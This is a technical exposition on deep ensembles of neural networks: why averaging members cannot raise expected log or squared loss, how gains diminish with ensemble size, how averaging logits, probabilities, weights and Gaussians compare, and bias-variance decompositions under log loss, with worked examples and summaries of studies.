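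The proof starts from the leave-one-out identity. If p̄₋ⱼ is the average of all the members except member j, then

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar p_{-j}, \qquad \bar p_{-j} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m\neq j}p_m$$

To check it, count how often a given member appears. Member m is missing from one leave-one-out average and present in the other M − 1, each time with weight 1/(M − 1). Its weights add up to 1, and dividing by M gives it the 1/M that it has in the full average. Applying Jensen's inequality to the M leave-one-out averages, instead of to the M members, gives

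$$\ell(\bar p) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\bar p_{-j})$$

This holds for any members. Suppose three members give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The three possible pairs have log losses of 0.357, 0.431 and 0.799. Their mean is 0.529, which is higher than the full ensemble's loss of 0.511. A particular pair can have a lower loss than the full ensemble, as the best pair does here, because the inequality applies only to the average loss after dropping a random member.

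The last step takes expectations over training runs. If the members are exchangeable, so that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, every leave-one-out average has the same distribution as an ordinary ensemble of M − 1 members, so all M terms on the right have the same expected value, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\bar p_M) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\bar p_{M-1})$$

where p̄_M now stands for the average of M members. Boosting, which trains each model to correct its predecessors, breaks exchangeability, and for such models Mattei and Garreau recommend a weighted average instead.

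In their counterexample, where the third member copies the first, the average of all three is (2p₁ + p₂)/3. Now write the average of the first two, which are independent draws from one recipe, as

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p_1+p_2}{3} + \frac{p_1+2p_2}{3}\right)$$

The two fractions on the right have the same distribution because the two networks are independent draws from the same training recipe. By Jensen's inequality, the pair's expected loss is therefore at most that of the trio with a copied network. For example, suppose each network gives the true class a probability of 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chance. A pair then has an expected log loss of 1.351. Adding a copy of the first network raises it to 1.364, while adding a third independent network lowers it to 1.296.

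Processing the forecast after averaging can also break the rule. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues, 2020) studied temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a constant to make it more or less confident. When each member's logits were divided by a fixed temperature before the probabilities were averaged, the theorem still applied. When the temperature was applied after averaging, log loss sometimes rose as the ensemble grew. A high temperature applied after averaging makes the loss a non-convex function of the average, so Jensen's inequality no longer applies.

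### Diminishing returns

The theorem rules out a rise in expected loss but does not give the size of the fall. For squared losses there is an exact answer. Suppose that independent training runs give some class a probability with mean μ and variance σ², and that the target is t. The variance of an average of M independent draws is σ²/M, so the expected squared error of the ensemble is

$$\mathbb{E}(\bar p_M - t)^2 = (\mu - t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

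A single network has expected squared error (μ − t)² + σ², where t is the target and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the prediction across training runs. Averaging infinitely many independently trained networks would remove the σ² term, and averaging M of them reduces the expected error by σ²(1 − 1/M). The Brier score is a sum of such squared errors, so M networks also achieve a fraction 1 − 1/M of the infinite ensemble's gain in expected Brier score.

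| Members | Share of the infinite ensemble's gain | Share added by the last member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.3% |

The customary five networks collect four fifths of what averaging can offer. Doubling the cost by training five more adds another tenth.

Log loss has no exact law of this kind, but there is a guaranteed minimum. Mattei and Garreau prove a stronger theorem for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive constant c. Adding the M-th member then lowers the expected loss by at least c(1 − ρ)σ²/(2M(M − 1)), where ρ is the correlation between members. For networks trained independently on a given dataset, ρ is 0. Log loss is strongly convex only in the true class's probability, where its curvature, 1/p², is at least 1, so c = 1. Each new member therefore lowers the expected log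 loss by at least σ²/(2M(M − 1)). Since 1/(M(M − 1)) equals 1/(M − 1) − 1/M, the steps add up neatly, and the total gain over a single network is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

The same fraction appears in this guarantee, but the guarantee is weak. If training runs give the true class a probability of 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chance, σ² is 0.04, and the theorem guarantees five members a gain of at least 0.016. Their actual expected gain is 0.243. The bound is so far below the actual gain because it uses the curvature of log loss at p = 1, where the curvature is smallest, while these networks give the true class a probability of at most 0.5.

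Lobacheva and colleagues give a closer estimate. They expand the logarithm around the mean μ of all possible training runs and find that

$$\mathbb{E}(-\ln \bar p_M) = -\ln\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 M} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the infinite ensemble's loss. The second is the variance approximation again, divided by M. This is the part of the loss that adding networks can still remove. The last term is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/M². The proof assumes that the networks' probabilities for the true class stay above some positive minimum, as softmax outputs do in practice.

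For large ensembles, the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does for squared losses. With few members, the remainder matters, and the share of the gain the ensemble achieves depends on how the training runs vary. The table gives the exact shares for three made-up cases.

| What a training run gives the true class | Share with 2 members | Share with 5 members |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, any case | 50% | 80% |
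| Log loss, 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chance | 50% | 83% |
| Log loss, 0.9 in 80% of runs, otherwise 0.1 | 67% | 91% |
| Log loss, 0.1 in 80% of runs, otherwise 0.9 | 32% | 68% |

If bad runs are rare, a second network is usually enough to reduce the damage from a bad first one, but if good runs are rare, the ensemble needs several networks before it is likely to contain a good one.

### Measured curves

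Real networks follow the law closely. Lobacheva and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in a hundred classes). They grouped the networks into ensembles of every size they could and fitted the average log loss with the curve c + bMᵃ, where theory gives a = −1 for large M. When the temperature was applied before averaging, the curve fitted well at every size, including a single network. The fitted exponent was slightly above −1 for every combination of network and dataset, so the loss approached its limit c a little more slowly than 1/M. The constant b, the most that averaging could gain, was larger when a low temperature made the networks overconfident. This is expected from the exact formula, since overconfident networks sometimes give the true class almost no probability.

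The regularity is useful for planning ensemble size. Using only six trained networks, Lobacheva and colleagues fitted the curve to ensembles of one to four members and predicted the loss of larger ensembles, after temperature scaling. Their prediction errors were ten to a hundred times smaller than the losses.

The El Niño study tested ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18 networks, a standard image architecture. Skill improved up to about 10 to 20 members and then levelled off. By the 1 − 1/M law, ensembles of that size already achieve 90% to 95% of the gain, so the rest would have been hard to see on a plot.

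Few people can afford to train many copies of a large language model, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the law to estimate the gain from an unlimited number of copies. They measure the gain from a pair and multiply it by M/(M − 1), which is 2 for a pair. If a pair gains 0.02 on a test set, the estimated gain is about 0.032 for five members and 0.04 for an unlimited number. They caution that the correction assumes the members are independent draws from one training recipe, which is generally not true of their ensembles. Some of their pairs combine two generations of Qwen models, which differ in more than their random seeds.

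## Averaging probabilities, logits, weights or Gaussian parameters

The standard recipe averages the members' probabilities, but several of the language-model studies described above averaged logits instead. Other researchers average the networks' weights, and in regression the standard recipe merges the members' Gaussians into one. The guarantee requires the loss to be convex in the averaged quantity, so each choice needs a separate convexity check.

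### Averaging logits

An ensemble can average its members' logits for each class and apply the softmax once, to the averages. In terms of probabilities, this is a geometric mean. A member's probability for class k is e raised to its logit, divided by a total that is the same for every class. Averaging the exponents therefore gives the M-th root of the product of the members' probabilities, up to a factor common to all classes. These geometric means need not add up to 1, so the softmax in effect divides each of them by their sum, Z:

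$$g_k = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad \tilde p_k = \frac{g_k}{Z}$$

*Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging log-probabilities gives the same scores as averaging logits, apart from a constant added to every class. The softmax removes that constant, so both procedures give the same prediction.

Z is never more than 1, because each geometric mean is at most the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means add up to 1. If the true class is y, the log loss is

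$$-\ln \tilde p_y = -\ln g_y + \ln Z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(-\ln p_{my}) + \ln Z$$

The guarantee still holds because ln Z is zero or negative. For members A (0.9, 0.1) and B (0.5, 0.5), the geometric means are 0.671 and 0.224, so Z is 0.894 and the prediction is (0.75, 0.25).

| Prediction | Log loss if class 1 is true | Log loss if class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the members' losses | 0.399 | 1.498 |
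| Averaged probabilities (0.7, 0.3) | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Averaged logits (0.75, 0.25) | 0.288 | 1.386 |

Averaging logits gains −ln Z = −ln 0.894 = 0.112 nats whichever class is true, while averaging probabilities gains 0.043 or 0.294 nats, depending on the true class. Z does not depend on the label, so the logit gain can be computed on unlabelled data.

In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) express the same gain as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's. In the example, the divergence is 0.092 to A and 0.131 to B, with a mean of 0.112. The normalised geometric mean minimises this average divergence over all the predictions the ensemble could make. Wood and colleagues use this result to split an ensemble's loss into bias, variance and diversity, but they don't claim that averaging logits performs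 better in practice.

Averaging logits can reduce log loss even when members agree on the true class's probability, provided they disagree about the other classes. Suppose two members predict (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.01, 0.39), and class 1 is true. Averaging their probabilities leaves the log loss at 0.511. Averaging their logits reduces it to 0.189, because each wrong class gets a low probability from one of the members, which lowers its combined probability. If class 2 is true instead, averaging logits gives a higher loss than averaging probabilities, 2.452 compared with 1.609.

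Averaging logits also makes temperature scaling simpler. If all members share one temperature, dividing the averaged logits by it gives the same result as dividing each member's logits before averaging. The loss remains convex in the logits, so the theorem that an extra member does not hurt on average still applies. For averaged probabilities, Lobacheva and colleagues found that applying a temperature after averaging could make the loss rise as the ensemble grew.

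### Why neither rule always wins

Averaging probabilities and averaging logits both give class probabilities that sum to 1. If the two predictions differ, each therefore gives some class more probability than the other does, so neither rule can have the lower log loss for every label. For A and B, the two rules have the same expected loss if class 1 occurs about 72.5% of the time. Averaging logits is better above that frequency and worse below it.

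With two classes, if all the members favour the same class, averaged logits favour it at least as strongly as averaged probabilities do, because the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a convex function of p above 0.5. Logit averaging then has the lower loss when that class is correct and the higher loss when it is not.

Averaging logits also gives confident members more influence. *HEDGE* (2026), which describes a five-model detector of AI-generated images, cites this as a reason to average logits, because the softmax squeezes large differences between logits into probabilities close to 0 or 1. With two classes, logit differences of 5 and 10 become probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.99995, so averaging probabilities almost erases the distinction.

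The distinction is worth keeping only if the extra confidence is justified. Suppose there are two classes and, as in the earlier ensemble, four members give the true class a probability of 0.9 while a fifth gives it less and less.

| Fifth member's probability | Members' mean loss | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.301 | 0.237 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
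| 0.001 | 1.466 | 0.328 | 0.523 |
| One in a billion | 4.229 | 0.329 | 2.475 |

Both rules satisfy the guarantee in every row. But the ln M limit keeps the loss of the averaged probabilities at or below 1.715 here. Averaged logits have no such limit, and in the last row one extremely confident network outweighs four good ones.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, proves that the average of several probability forecasts has a Brier score and a logarithmic score no worse than the forecasts' average scores. Murphy then warns that the proof, which uses Jensen's inequality, does not apply to averaged logits. Chopra, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Capacity*, use the same inequality to prove that averaged logits never have a higher binary cross-entropy (log loss) than their members do on average.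 Both results are correct because Murphy's explanation covers only the Brier score. The warning would be wrong for log loss.

The proof by Chopra and colleagues is short. With two classes, let z be the logit for class 1 relative to class 2, and let y be 1 if class 1 is true and 0 otherwise. The log loss is

$$\ell(y, z) = \ln(1 + e^{z}) - yz$$

The term yz is linear in z, so it contributes equally to the average loss and to the loss at the average logit, and cancels out of the gain. The gain is therefore the average of ln(1 + eᶻ) minus its value at the average logit, which is never negative because the function is convex. Members A and B have logits of 2.197 and 0, where the function equals 2.303 and 0.693, with a mean of 1.498. At the average logit, 1.099, it equals 1.386, so the gain is 0.112, as before.

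Chopra and colleagues also derive an approximation for members whose logits differ only modestly. If p is the probability at the average logit and V is the variance of the members' logits, the gain is roughly p(1 − p)V/2. For A and B this gives 0.75 × 0.25 × 1.207/2 = 0.113. For a given V, the gain is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Unlike log loss, the Brier score is not convex in the logits, because it has an upper limit. As the logit for the true class falls, the score flattens out near its maximum of 2. For two classes, the second derivative has the same sign as 3p − 1, where p is the probability of the true class, so the curvature changes sign at p = 1/3. Murphy instead places the change at 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. With two classes, averaging logits is guaranteed to give a Brier score no worse than the members' average as long as every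 member gives the true class a probability of at least 1/3. Below that, the guarantee can fail, as it does when two members give the true class 0.01 and 0.3.

| Prediction | Probability of the true class | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.01 | 1.960 | 4.605 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.980 | 1.204 |
| Mean of the members' scores | | 1.470 | 2.905 |
| Averaged logits | 0.062 | 1.761 | 2.785 |
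| Averaged probabilities | 0.155 | 1.428 | 1.864 |

Averaging logits gives a better log loss than the members' average but a worse Brier score. Averaging probabilities improves both.

### Experiments comparing the two rules

Researchers have long called logit averaging the product rule. According to Wood and colleagues, earlier work found that it could do better or worse than averaging probabilities, depending on the conditions.

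The clearest recent result in favour of averaging logits comes from Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*. They trained separate networks on the audio and the video of CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors speak phrases with different emotions, and combined the networks' predictions in three ways. Averaging logits was the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging the plain probabilities was the least accurate. Averaging probabilities after temperature scaling, with one temperature for the audio networks and one for the video networks, came in between. The order stayed the same when they varied the mix of audio and video networks in an ensemble of eight.

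Temperature scaling closed part of the gap, so some of the advantage of averaging logits probably came from the members' poorly scaled confidence rather than from the averaging rule. The members of these ensembles also see different inputs. An audio network may have strong evidence on a clip where a video network has almost none, and a rule that favours confident members suits that situation. In a standard deep ensemble, every member sees the same input and has learned from the same data, so a difference in confidence is weaker evidence about which member is right.

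The two rules can differ in accuracy because they can pick different classes. If three members in a two-class problem give class 1 probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.12, averaging the probabilities gives 0.507, so the ensemble picks class 1. Averaging the logits gives class 1 a probability of 0.475, so the ensemble picks class 2. With two members and two classes this cannot happen, because both rules pick the class that the more confident member prefers.

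Murphy's comparison gives weaker support for averaging logits. It combined five independent runs of one language-model agent, which searched the web before forecasting yes-or-no events, and tested them on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Averaging logits gave a small improvement over averaging probabilities, but Murphy notes that the advantage was not consistent. Averaging logits can also help when a run fails and falls back on a forecast of 0.5. If four runs forecast 0.95 and one fails, averaging probabilities gives 0.86 and averaging logits gives 0.913. The logit average has the lower loss if the event happens and the higher loss if it does not.

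*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.037 for a Bayesian method that combines log-odds (another name for two-class logits), against 0.054 for simple averaging. The method treats each model as an independent source of evidence, a much stronger assumption than logit averaging makes. If the evidence is independent, log-odds should be added rather than averaged. For example, if five identical networks each give a class a probability of 0.9, starting from even odds, adding their log-odds gives odds of 59,049 to 1, while averaging leaves the probability at 0.9. The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so adding their log-odds would count much of the same evidence repeatedly, and the guarantee does not cover sums either.

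Some methods average during training, which changes what the network learns. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) does this to decode speech from brain recordings.

### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of several networks produces a single network, which needs no more storage or computation than one member. But log loss is not convex in the weights, and the averaged network can do much worse than every member. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its logit for class 1 is uvx, where x is the input. One training run ends with both weights at 2 and another with both at −2, so the two networks compute the same logit, 4x. At x = 1, each gives class 1 a probability of 0.982, so if class 1 is true, each has a loss of 0.018. The averaged weights are both 0, so the averaged network gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. Averaging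 the two networks' probabilities or logits would have left the loss at 0.018.

Real networks have the same kind of symmetry, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Fort and colleagues found that independently initialized networks have nearly orthogonal weights, which suggests that separate runs rarely end close enough together for plain weight averaging to be safe.

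Snapshots from one training run are much closer to each other. Chopra and colleagues use an exponential moving average, which updates a running average of the weights as training proceeds:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

Here θ_t is the network's weights at step t, and β, slightly below 1, sets how far back the average reaches. If the logits are approximately linear in the weights over the region the snapshots cover, the averaged weights give approximately the averaged logits, so the logit inequality approximately holds. Chopra and colleagues point out that the logits may not be close to linear further away, so they test the method instead of relying on this argument.

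Their task was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. On the Criteo dataset, the moving average raised AUC from 81.59% to 81.65% for one architecture and from 81.62% to 81.67% for another. These gains are small, since researchers in this field usually consider 0.1 points meaningful, but they require no extra computation at prediction time. Averaging the outputs of independently trained networks helped more on Criteo, because independent runs differ more than snapshots of one run. On some of their other datasets, averaging along a single run was relatively stronger.

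Another way to get a single network is distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to match the ensemble's averaged logits. The guarantee for averaged logits would also hold for a student that matched them exactly, but Chopra and colleagues note that the inequality does not directly cover one that only approximates the ensemble.

### Merging Gaussians in regression

In regression, each member predicts a Gaussian with mean μ_m and variance σ_m². Averaging the members' densities gives a mixture of M Gaussians. The guarantee holds for this mixture, because the proof works for any positive numbers, including densities above 1. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, since this makes quantiles easier to compute:

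$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

Leaving out a constant shared by all Gaussians, the log loss of a Gaussian at the observed value y is

$$\frac{\ln \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose two members both predict a mean of 0, with variances of 1 and 100, and the true value is 0. Their losses are 0 and 2.303, which average 1.15. The mixture has a loss of 0.60. The single Gaussian has a variance of 50.5 and a loss of 1.96, which is worse than the members' average, so replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian breaks the guarantee.

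When the members agree on the mean and the true value equals it, each Gaussian's log loss is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The merged Gaussian's variance is the average of the members' variances, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The merged Gaussian's loss is therefore higher than the members' average loss unless their variances are equal. The guarantee for squared error still holds for the averaged mean, so a regression ensemble can improve on its members' average squared error while its log loss is worse than their average.

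The replacement does not always do worse than the mixture. The table adds a second case, in which the true value is 10, and another way of getting a single Gaussian, explained below.

| Prediction | Log loss if the truth is 0 | Log loss if the truth is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the members' losses | 1.15 | 26.40 |
| Mixture of the two Gaussians | 0.60 | 3.50 |
| Single Gaussian, same mean and variance (0, 50.5) | 1.96 | 2.95 |
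| Single Gaussian, averaged precisions (0, 1.98) | 0.34 | 25.59 |

When the true value is 10, the single Gaussian beats even the mixture, because it puts more probability on values that far out. If the mixture describes the outcomes correctly, matching its mean and variance gives the lowest expected log loss of any single Gaussian. The mixture itself would still do better on average, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

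The last row, the normalised geometric mean of the members' Gaussians, is the regression counterpart of averaging logits. It is itself a Gaussian. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the average of the members' precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average of their means. The earlier proof applies with an integral in place of the sum Z, so the guarantee holds. The gain is 0.81 nats in both columns. But when the truth is 10, the loss is still very high, because the member with a variance of 1 puts almost all its probability near 0 and its precision dominates the average.

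To get the log loss guarantee in regression, an engineer can score the mixture directly, which requires only the M densities at the observed value. The mixture's quantiles have no simple formula, so computing them takes a numerical search.

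## Which variance averaging removes, and what happens to bias

Ensembles are usually said to succeed because averaging reduces variance. A network's prediction varies with both the random seed and the training set. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so averaging them reduces only the variance that comes from the seed. Under log loss, averaging probabilities can also change the bias, which never happens under squared error.

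### Bias and variance under squared error

Take one input, and let f be the prediction of a network trained on a randomly drawn training set D with a random seed S. The seed stands for the starting weights, the shuffling and every other source of chance in training. If the outcome is y, and its mean for this input is t, the expected squared error has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(y-f)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(y-t)^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}f-t)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{variance}}$$

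No model can remove the noise. The bias is the error of the average prediction over all training sets and seeds, and the variance measures how widely single predictions scatter around that average. The law of total variance splits the scatter by its source:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_S[f \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_S(f \mid D)\big]}_{\text{training-run variance}}$$

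*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) applies this law to neural networks. It defines data variance as the variance of an ensemble of infinitely many networks, whose predictions depend on the training set but not on the random seeds.

Now train M networks on the same D. Once D is fixed, averaging divides the variance of their predictions by M, as in the earlier formula for squared losses. Averaging over training sets then gives

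$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f_M) = \text{data variance} + \frac{\text{training-run variance}}{M}$$

The bias stays the same because the mean prediction does.

In this invented example, the true value is 10, there is no noise, and there are two equally likely training sets and two equally likely seeds.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Training set 2 | 11 | 15 | 13 |

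The overall mean is 12, so the squared bias is 2² = 4. The two row averages are each 1 away from 12, so the data variance is 1. Each prediction is 2 away from its row's average, so the training-run variance is 4.

| Networks averaged | Bias | Data variance | Training-run variance left | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
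| Unlimited | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If five networks were each trained on a fresh dataset, averaging would divide both variances by five, and the expected error would be 4 + 5/5 = 5, the same as for an unlimited number of networks trained on one dataset. Bagging is an attempt to imitate fresh datasets with resampled data.

How the variance splits between data and seeds depends on which is taken first. Suppose we swap the two predictions for training set 2, so that seed 1 gives 15 and seed 2 gives 11. Each seed now averages 12 over the two training sets, so splitting by seed first attributes all 5 units of variance to data and none to seeds. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) points out this ambiguity and adds a separate term for the variance that data and initial weights explain only jointly. In the altered example, data alone explains 1 unit,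 the seed alone 0, and the two jointly 4. For a deep ensemble, the relevant split starts with the data, because the members share a training set. Averaging divides both the seed's own part and the joint part by M, so the expected errors in the table do not change.

### An expectation and an inequality

Jensen's inequality applies to one particular set of predictions and does not require the networks to be independent. Suppose the target is 10 and two networks trained on training set 1 predict 9 and 13. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5, while the squared error of their average prediction, 11, is 1.

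The variance formula describes the average result over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and it assumes that the members are independent draws once the dataset is fixed. Two copies of one network are not independent, so averaging them leaves the training-run variance at 4 instead of halving it. With the stronger assumption of independence, the formula gives the size of the gain, which is a fraction 1 − 1/M of the training-run variance. For five networks, the gain is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, the difference between 9 and 5.8 in the table.

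That expression contains neither data variance nor bias. Errors that every member makes because of the shared training set or bias appear in both the members' losses and the ensemble's loss, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. An engineer who looks at how much five members disagree therefore learns only about the training-run variance.

### Measuring the two variances

How much this matters depends on how large the data variance is. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, measured both parts with small networks of three hidden layers. To have a known true function, they fitted a random forest to a protein structure dataset and treated it as the truth. They used a second forest to set the noise level, and could then generate as many sets of targets as they liked for the same inputs.

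They then trained two groups of 50 networks. In the first group, every network had the same targets, so the variance between the networks estimated the training-run variance. In the second, each network had freshly simulated targets, so the variance estimated the sum of the training-run variance and the data variance. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gave the data variance. They averaged these estimates over 5,000 unseen test points and repeated the experiment with increasingly large training sets.

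With fewer than about 5,000 training points, data variance was the larger part. It was still substantial with many more, and as the number of training points N grew, it shrank roughly as 1/√N, although standard theory predicts 1/N. The experiment redrew only the targets, not the inputs, so it probably understates how much a completely new training set would change the predictions.

The threshold of 5,000 is specific to that dataset. On four other simulated benchmarks, Sluijterman and colleagues estimated the two parts with a method that needs less computation, and training-run variance was larger than data variance on each, though sometimes only slightly. On the Boston housing data, training-run variance was 1.52 and data variance was 0.91. By the formula above, five members would cut the total from 2.43 to 1.21, and an unlimited number would cut it only to 0.91. On the concrete-strength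 data, training-run variance was 6.45 and data variance was 6.02, so five members would cut the total from 12.47 to 7.31. The sum of the two estimates was within 5% of a direct measurement of the total on three of the four benchmarks, but about a fifth too high on the other.

The neglected part does the most harm when someone uses the members' spread to state a margin of error. The 80% confidence intervals from ordinary deep ensembles tended to be too narrow. Sluijterman and colleagues widened them by repeating the last 30% of each member's training on simulated targets, which brought coverage closer to 80% on seven of eight benchmarks. The predictions stayed the same. Where all the members shared a large bias, as they did on some test inputs, the wider intervals could still miss the truth.

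Results for deep classifiers point the other way. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained one ensemble on the full dataset and others on copies in which every example had a random weight, a form of bootstrap that approximates drawing new data. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. For members A (0.9, 0.1) and B (0.5, 0.5), this is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. Across a range of classification tasks, the random seed accounted for most of the disagreement, and the choice of data for less.

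The two studies used different measures and very different networks, so their shares are not directly comparable. A small network fitted to a few thousand noisy measurements is likely to depend heavily on those measurements, while training a deep classifier can end in many more solutions. A regression ensemble trained on a small dataset will therefore probably leave much of the variance in place. For large image classifiers, the evidence suggests that the seed is the main source of variance.

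### Why log loss needs its own decomposition

The squared-error decomposition does not give a sensible variance term when applied directly to log loss. Suppose a training run is equally likely to produce member A's predictions or member B's, so that the mean prediction is (0.7, 0.3). If we take the loss of this mean prediction as the bias, the variance is the average excess loss that remains, which is 0.043 if class 1 is true and 0.294 if class 2 is true. These are the Jensen gaps from before. They are a poor measure of variance because the scatter of a model's predictions should not depend on which class is correct.

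Heskes (1998), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators*, solved this by choosing a different centre. Squared error has the convenient property that the mean is the point closest to all the predictions on average. For log loss, Heskes defined the central prediction p* as the distribution with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p*‖p), to the predictions p that training might produce. That distribution is the normalised geometric mean, or in other words the softmax of the expected logits. If the true probabilities are q, the expected log loss is

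$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance no longer depends on q. For A and B, the central prediction is (0.75, 0.25) and the variance is 0.112. If class 1 occurs 70% of the time, the noise is 0.611 and the bias is 0.006. The noise, bias and variance add up to 0.729, the mean of the expected losses of A (0.765) and B (0.693).

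Squared error and KL divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Each is defined by a strictly convex function F, and the divergence from y to x is the height of F at y above the tangent drawn at x. A sum of squares gives squared distance, and Σ p ln p gives KL divergence. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof that the expected divergence splits into noise, bias and variance for every member of the family. The central prediction comes from averaging the slopes of F at the predictions, rather than the predictions themselves. For squared error, the slope is proportional to the prediction, so this is the ordinary mean. For KL divergence, the slope is the logarithm plus a constant, so this averages log-probabilities. Pfau wrote the note in 2013 and describes the result as already known.

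Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that, among continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after a change of variables split cleanly into bias and variance. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, therefore has no such decomposition.

### What each averaging rule does to bias

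Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, used this decomposition to compare the two ways of combining classifiers. Averaging logits leaves the bias unchanged because the central prediction depends only on the expected logits, and these are the same for an average of several networks as for one network. The variance falls, so averaging logits has the same effect on bias and variance under log loss as plain averaging has under squared error.

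Averaging probabilities also reduces the variance, but it shifts the central prediction. If two independent training runs each produce A or B, their averaged probability for class 1 is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.7 half the time, and 0.5 a quarter of the time. Averaging the logits of these values, weighted by how often they occur, and converting back gives a central prediction of 0.726, compared with 0.75 for a single network.

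| | Bias if class 1 is true | Bias if class 2 is true | Variance | Expected loss if class 1 is true | Expected loss if class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.112 | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Two networks, averaged logits | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.056 | 0.343 | 1.442 |
| Two networks, averaged probabilities | 0.321 | 1.294 | 0.057 | 0.378 | 1.351 |

Some rows differ by 0.001 from the sum of their parts because of rounding. Averaging probabilities raises the bias if class 1 is true and lowers it if class 2 is true. Gupta and colleagues prove that this can happen with a similar pair of predictions, 0.8 and 0.6.

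When class 1 occurs only some of the time, averaging probabilities lowers the bias if the class's frequency is below about 74%. The single network's central prediction is 75%, so in this example the bias falls when the networks are more than slightly overconfident.

### The WideResNet experiment

Gupta and colleagues tested which way the bias moves in practice by training WideResNet 28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They combined the networks by both rules and estimated the bias, variance and log loss from 20 draws of each ensemble size.

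As the ensemble grew, the bias of the averaged logits stayed essentially constant, as the theory requires, while the bias of the averaged probabilities fell on both datasets. Variance fell by similar amounts under both rules, so averaging probabilities gave the lower log loss. Most of the improvement from averaging probabilities still came from lower variance rather than lower bias. Burenko and Vetrov found the opposite ranking for accuracy, which need not follow log loss.

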